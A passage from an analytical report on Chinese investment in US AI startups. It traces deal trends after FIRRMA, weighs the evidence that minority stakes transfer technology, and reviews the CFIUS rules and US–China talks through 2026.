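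US venture investment in China fell even faster, dropping about three quarters from $19.6 billion in 2018 to $5 billion in 2019, although no comparable US law restricted it at the time. This shows that cross-border venture investment can collapse without investment screening. The comparison is limited, however, because the 2018 total included US investors' shares of a few very large rounds, including a $14 billion round for the payments company Ant Financial, and much of the fall came from the absence of such rounds in 2019. The slump also hit companies in China directly, whereas it affected US startups only through their Chinese backers' finances.

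In 2019 the number of deals with Chinese investors declined in every industry and at every stage of funding. Information and communications technology had the smallest drop of the leading sectors in the first half of the year, 6 percent, while most of the others fell by 15 to 30 percent. This suggests that the filing requirement was not the main cause, since it should have reduced deals most among companies with sensitive technology. The test is rough, because Rhodium classifies many software companies outside information technology.

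CFIUS also put pressure on Chinese investors without using its new powers. In 2019 it made the technology company Beijing Kunlun agree to sell the dating app Grindr, and made iCarbonX sell its stake in PatientsLikeMe, a health research company. Hanemann and colleagues note that both cases arose because the investors had not voluntarily submitted their deals for review, not because of FIRRMA. Other investors could have concluded that completed deals were no longer safe, which would have discouraged them even without FIRRMA. Kunlun still joined a funding round for Pony.ai, the self-driving company, in early 2020.

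Startups had their own reasons to seek other investors. Hanemann and colleagues point out that American companies could raise plenty of money at home without regulatory risk. Chinese investors had once been useful to startups that hoped to sell in China, but their help became less valuable as the two countries' technology markets grew more separate.

FIRRMA probably explains much of why state-owned investors retreated and why Chinese investors avoided companies that had to file. How much it contributed to the wider 2019 decline is much less certain, because the Chinese slump and the worsening political relationship came at the same time. Separating these causes would require comparing startups that had to file with similar ones that did not, before and after November 2018, but Rhodium's published totals do not divide the deals that way.

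### From 2020 onwards

The full FIRRMA rules took effect in February 2020, at almost the same time as the pandemic. The number of rounds fell again that year, and almost all of the decline came from financial and business services, which lost more than 30 rounds, and consumer products, which lost 15. Health and biotechnology rose to 132 of the 249 rounds. Fear of CFIUS does not easily explain this increase, since an analyst had told Reuters in 2019 that the committee was stepping up its scrutiny of foreign investment in biotechnology. The pandemic is a more obvious explanation.

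Chinese investment in US startups recovered in early 2021. Hanemann and colleagues counted 92 rounds with Chinese investors in the first quarter, worth an estimated $1.3 billion, compared with an average of about 62 rounds and $0.8 billion per quarter in 2020. One of the deals they mention was for an AI company, the self-driving vehicle developer PlusAI, which they list at $243 million with Manbang Group as the Chinese investor. Tencent also invested in the social media company Reddit. These figures are preliminary and cover only one quarter, but they show that large Chinese investments were still possible a year after the full rules came into force.

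The risk of review remained. CFIUS was by then asking investors to submit unreported venture deals they had completed since 2018. Hanemann and colleagues expected this enforcement and high startup valuations to hold back Chinese investors for the rest of the year.

*Quad AI*, which covers investments up to 2021, found that the number of Chinese AI deals in the United States was still below its 2017 peak. In its 2023 summary, CSET reported that Chinese investors were increasingly backing promising AI companies outside the United States, with growth in Southeast Asia from a low base.

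The United States nevertheless remained the leading foreign destination for investment by China's big AI companies, with Britain and Singapore some way behind. *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (Luong, 2024), by a CSET analyst, bases this finding on Crunchbase data about the foreign investments of companies such as Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and SenseTime from 2019 to 2023. Compulsory filing began before that period, so the law did not drive these companies out of the American market.

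Luong's analysis does not continue the earlier series because it combines five years of data, covers only selected companies and leaves out the venture funds that make most Chinese investments in US startups. Rhodium's yearly totals in the 2021 edition end with 2020 and do not separate AI from other industries. These studies therefore cannot show whether Chinese participation in US AI funding rose or fell after 2021.

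## The argument over restricting Chinese investment

The case for restricting Chinese investment in US startups has four premises:

1. Chinese investors hold stakes in startups that matter to national security.
2. A minority stake gives them access to a startup's technology or influence over its decisions.
3. The Chinese state benefits from that access or influence.
4. Government screening can prevent the harm at an acceptable cost.

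There is good public evidence that Chinese investors hold such stakes, but much less that the stakes have moved technology to China.

### The Pentagon's case and its influence

Brown and Singh argue in the DIUx report that commercial startups now develop much of the technology the US military will need, including AI, robotics and autonomous vehicles, whereas the military once got much of its advanced technology from government-sponsored research. A Chinese investor in one of these startups can gain experience with the technology as early as American investors do. If China's military gets the same technology at the same time, the United States could lose its lead. Brown and Singh add that even if no technology leaks, the Defense Department may be unable to work with a startup that has a Chinese investor.

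Supporters of restrictions argued that neither of the government's main tools dealt with Chinese investment in startups. CFIUS could not yet review most minority stakes. Export controls mostly covered specific products, but venture investors often buy into a company long before it has a product to control. A young company might also lack the staff to understand the export rules.

The report circulated inside the government in early 2017 and came out in March 2018. By then, as MacroPolo notes, Senator John Cornyn had cited it as an inspiration for his 2017 bill, which became FIRRMA. The White House and several cabinet members also backed the bill, so it is hard to say how much difference the report made.

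### Which startups have Chinese investors

A fifth of the top AI startups had a Chinese investor by 2020, but Chinese investors joined only 2 percent of US AI deals in 2019, and CSET calls them minor players in AI markets outside China. The first figure matters more if the concern is leaked technology, because one investor with access to a leading company's designs could be enough to leak them, however little it invested. The 2 percent figure is more relevant, and reassuring, if the concern is that American AI startups will come to depend on Chinese money.

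Some estimates of Chinese investment in US AI are much larger than others. *China's Access to Foreign AI Technology* (Hannas and Chang, 2019), a CSET study of how China obtains AI research from abroad, cites CB Insights data showing 641 Chinese investments in US "AI tech" between 2012 and mid-2017, worth $19 billion. Brown and Singh's AI total, also from CB Insights, was only about $1.3 billion over a longer period. The larger figures probably cover many kinds of technology besides AI.

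### What a minority stake gives an investor

A board seat can give an investor technical information, which is why FIRRMA covers it. It is harder to establish that Chinese venture investors have used such rights to move technology to China, and MacroPolo's critique of the DIUx report centres on this point. In the report, Brown and Singh show that the Chinese government wants American technology and that Chinese investors buy into American startups, and they infer that the investors are part of the government's effort. MacroPolo accepts that this conclusion is compatible with the facts, but objects that Brown and Singh barely try to explain how a stake without control would transfer technology.

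The clearest example in the DIUx report is Quixey, a Silicon Valley startup that made software for searching inside apps. Alibaba was a large investor in Quixey and one of its most important customers. According to Brown and Singh, who cite a 2016 *Washington Post* article, Alibaba refused to pay for a custom contract to supply search technology for Alibaba's operating system. When Quixey ran short of cash, Alibaba negotiated favourable terms for new financing, which put it in a better position to bid later for Quixey's technology or the whole company.

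The case shows how an investor can put pressure on a startup, but it is weak evidence of technology transfer. Much of Alibaba's leverage came from the unpaid bill, and any big customer could have withheld payment. Brown and Singh do not claim that Alibaba obtained the technology through its shares or passed anything to the Chinese government. Some of their other examples do not involve venture stakes. In one, hackers altered a company's sales figures to make it more willing to sell. They acknowledge that they have too few examples to show a standard method.

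CSET writes that some investors in China clearly invest abroad to extract sensitive information or technology, but its summary gives no example. The scarcity of documented cases is not strong evidence of safety, because an investor who hears technical plans at a board meeting and repeats them in Beijing may leave no trace. Hannas and Chang think many transfers of AI technology to China, possibly most, are unmonitored and unknown outside China.

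*The Weaponization of Capital* (2022), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, cites a Harvard Business School study of foreign investments in US startups from 1974 to 2015. Using these data and a theoretical model, the researchers concluded that knowledge might spill over to other countries, and that the US government might therefore do best to deter such investments by making them more expensive. The study supports the idea that a stake can transmit knowledge, but it covers foreign investors in general, not Chinese investors specifically.

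### Whether the Chinese state benefits

The Chinese government has openly encouraged technology investment abroad. Hannas and Chang quote the July 2017 national AI plan, in which China's State Council promised to support Chinese AI companies that make venture investments, buy companies or set up research centres overseas. They list government-backed venture funds among dozens of channels through which China acquires technology, alongside joint research, recruitment of scientists and Chinese companies' laboratories in the United States. They judge that the main channels for AI are legal, which makes it harder for the US government to respond.

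Hannas and Chang think investment funds play a more critical role than the laboratories, and name ZhenFund, TechCode and Sinovation Ventures. They mostly report the size and focus of these firms' portfolios. ZhenFund had backed some 33 AI companies, many with US offices, and described itself as a bridge for people returning from overseas to start businesses in China. Know-how could move to China openly this way, but that does not show that the fund collected technology for the state. Hannas and Chang leave open how far the government coordinates the different channels, and say outsiders usually cannot trace a request for a particular technology to a government office.

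Most of the investors were also private. Hanemann and colleagues found no state-owned Chinese investor in 89 percent of the rounds they counted. According to MacroPolo, state-backed funds were among the least active Chinese investors in Silicon Valley. People there told MacroPolo that these funds had no track record or contacts and could not get into good deals. Brown and Singh cited Sinovation's official awards, including its designation as a national technology incubator, as evidence that the government sponsored it. MacroPolo replies that Chinese authorities give out such titles freely, including to water parks.

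Private ownership weakens the claim that Beijing directs these investors. Beijing could still benefit from their investments, because a private company that learns something useful from a startup strengthens China's AI industry whatever its motive. Brown and Singh argue that the Communist Party's political control keeps investments in line with national goals even without central coordination. This argument is difficult to test because almost any investment in advanced technology would fit those goals.

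CSET's data allow a partial test of whether the Chinese government steers investors towards military technology. If it did, Chinese investors' portfolios abroad should contain an unusually large share of defence-relevant AI companies. CSET found no sign of this in deals up to 2019, but had only low to moderate confidence in its findings on which AI applications Chinese investors chose. The result covers Chinese investments everywhere outside China, not only in the United States. CSET also compared companies by application, which can hide military uses. Software that guides delivery robots might also guide military drones, so an investor with military interests could have a portfolio that looks civilian.

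Congress requires an annual evaluation of whether any country or company has a coordinated strategy to acquire US makers of critical technologies, but the findings are classified. CFIUS says in its annual report for 2025 that it cannot give a meaningful unclassified summary of the intelligence agencies' conclusions.

### Rare harmful deals and the cost of screening

Statistics about the deals Chinese investors choose can look harmless even if one or two of those deals do serious damage. By the rough calculation in the previous section, Chinese investors joined about 28 US AI deals in 2019, so a single harmful one would barely change the averages. CSET makes a similar point about its own findings, comparing such deals to needles in a haystack and warning that regulators will have trouble finding them without disrupting the wider market.

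Aggregate data cannot rule out rare, serious harm, so it cannot show that screening is unnecessary. But if only a few deals are dangerous, a ban on all Chinese investment would mostly stop harmless ones. The possibility of such harm is therefore a better argument for targeted screening, focused on sensitive companies and investors with real access to them, than for a ban. FIRRMA roughly follows this targeted approach.

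It is hard to know in advance which companies are sensitive. FIRRMA's main filing requirement depends on export controls, and Brown and Singh had warned that these often lag behind new technology. The National Security Commission on AI proposed mandatory filing for every Chinese or Russian investment in an AI company, which would avoid relying on those controls. CFIUS could then examine each deal and clear the harmless ones.

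The extra work might be manageable. CFIUS received 347 filings in 2025, according to a summary by the law firm Reed Smith, *CFIUS annual report for 2025* (2026), so another 28 would add about 8 percent. But the number of added filings could be much larger now that so many startups use AI, and someone would have to decide which of them count as AI companies. Startups would also have to spend time and pay legal fees to file, and some would turn down Chinese money that the committee would have approved.

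MacroPolo thinks US startups could manage without Chinese money because American investors have plenty, but it worries more about losing the connections that come with the money. HAX, the hardware programme that Brown and Singh misidentified as a Chinese venture firm, brings startups to Shenzhen for four to eight months to develop prototypes. The city has so many factories, engineers and electronics markets that entrepreneurs considered a week there worth a month in the United States. A rule against any investor with links to China could cut off American robot and drone makers from this help.

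MacroPolo nevertheless expected that the United States would need some new controls. It asked policymakers to decide first whether they were worried about where an investor operates, who founded it or whose money it invests.

Restricting venture stakes would also leave other routes for technology transfer open. Brown and Singh list eight besides investments and acquisitions, including cyber theft, industrial espionage and academic study. Hannas and Chang doubt that any persuasion or penalty would make China give up its methods. They propose five policies, including better government data on technology transfer and easier immigration for AI specialists, but none is a new limit on investment.

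CFIUS can impose conditions on a deal instead of simply approving or blocking it. For example, it can forbid a company to share certain technical information with an investor, or restrict communication between them. Such conditions let a startup keep the money while limiting the investor's access, but compliance has to be monitored. CFIUS adopted measures of some kind for 25 of the notices filed in 2025, about 12 percent. At the end of that year it was monitoring 234 agreements and conditions, and its member agencies had made 40 site visits during the year.

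### Chinese money in American funds

FDD also wants CFIUS to review Chinese limited partners. It estimates that over about ten years Chinese investors acquired limited-partner stakes worth more than $7.4 billion in US private equity and venture funds. FDD argues that the growth of this total since 2018 suggests FIRRMA did not go far enough. But a cumulative total grows with any new investment, so the increase alone is little evidence that the law fell short.

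The argument for review is that limited partners often receive regular reports on a fund's strategy and the companies it owns. A state investor with stakes in many funds could combine these reports to see where American technology was heading, even though a single report may reveal little. FDD's main example is China Investment Corporation, a sovereign wealth fund that manages nearly $1 trillion. Private equity funds it backed made at least 613 investments outside China between 2007 and 2019, including 177 in the United States. FDD also describes TSVC, a Silicon Valley venture firm that invested early in Zoom. TSVC appears to raise its money mainly from Tsinghua Holdings, an arm of a Chinese university.

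FDD argues that rights to information now matter as much as board seats once did. It proposes that CFIUS review limited-partner stakes that give indirect access to critical and emerging technologies. It also wants the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, to make funds report money from limited partners with ties to the Chinese Communist Party.

The evidence of harm is thin. FDD itself describes the vulnerabilities as "largely theoretical" and says what Beijing does with the information is conjecture. Its examples show that Chinese institutions had money in American funds, but not that they learned anything sensitive about the technology.

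Existing law already covers limited partners who get confidential technical information about a startup with critical technologies, so the proposal to widen it would mainly affect those who see only financial results and general news about the portfolio. Investors also often commit money to a fund before it has chosen its companies, so CFIUS would have to judge a stake without knowing which technologies were involved. Disclosure would avoid this problem and give analysts data on indirect investment that they now lack, although funds and their investors would lose some privacy.

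### Rules in force in 2026

Neither the Commission's proposal nor FDD's had become part of the CFIUS rules by August 2026. The main change since 2021 has been in how presidents want officials to use existing powers. An executive order of September 2022 added investment trends across an industry to the factors CFIUS considers. A small venture capital stake may therefore look more worrying if investors from the same country are buying into many similar startups.

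President Trump's America First Investment Policy, a February 2025 White House memorandum (*NSPM-3*), is more explicit about China and lists technology first among the sectors to protect from China-affiliated investors. Liu (2026), in the Council on Foreign Relations analysis *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*, notes that the policy is not a blanket ban and still welcomes passive investment without control. Because "technology" is so broad, much depends on how officials judge each deal.

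Chinese investors accounted for 33 full notices to CFIUS in 2025, more than investors from any other country, according to the committee's latest annual report. But that total includes repeat filings for deals that the parties withdrew and refiled. When CFIUS counted each deal once, investors from Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Canada had the most. Chinese investors were involved in 8 of the year's cases concerning critical technology companies, compared with 20 for Japanese investors.

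These figures combine takeovers with smaller stakes and do not separate out AI or venture capital deals, so they cannot measure Chinese participation in startup rounds. They also leave out many deals that the parties never reported. CFIUS identified thousands of potentially relevant unreported deals in 2025, opened official inquiries into 62 and requested filings for nine.

### Proposals and talks with China

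In the 2025 memorandum, the administration said it would seek to restrict foreign adversaries' access to American talent and operations in sensitive technologies, especially AI, and to widen the range of "emerging and foundational" technologies under the committee's authority. If the Commerce Department added more AI products to that category, more startups might have to file before giving a Chinese investor a board seat.

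The Treasury is also planning a fast track for trusted foreign investors, though few Chinese investors are likely to qualify. CFIUS began testing the Known Investor Program with frequent filers from several countries in May 2025, and the Treasury asked for public comments in February 2026. Under the proposal, an investor would need at least three separate filings in the past three years, according to *Public Comments Closing Soon on Known Investor Program* by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. It would also need limited ties to adversary countries, as Hughes Hubbard's *CFIUS Seeks Public Input on Proposed Known Investor Program* explains. The programme was still a pilot in July 2026.

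The fast track could discourage indirect Chinese investment without extending the committee's jurisdiction. Applicants would have to disclose their investment partners in adversary countries, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Proposes CFIUS Known Investor Program*. A European venture firm that wanted quicker US approval might therefore turn away Chinese limited partners.

Talks with China could lead to looser restrictions. At their Beijing summit in May 2026, the two governments agreed to create a Board of Investment, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes only as a forum for discussing investment issues. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that officials still had to discuss the details, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump, Xi to Set Up Trade and Investment Boards, China Says* (2026). Liu notes that the governments' statements did not specify which Chinese investments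 would be welcome or how the governments would treat venture capital and passive stakes. Liu thinks China could use the board to seek looser restrictions in return for buying American goods, but the summit agreement itself did not change any rules on investment in startups.
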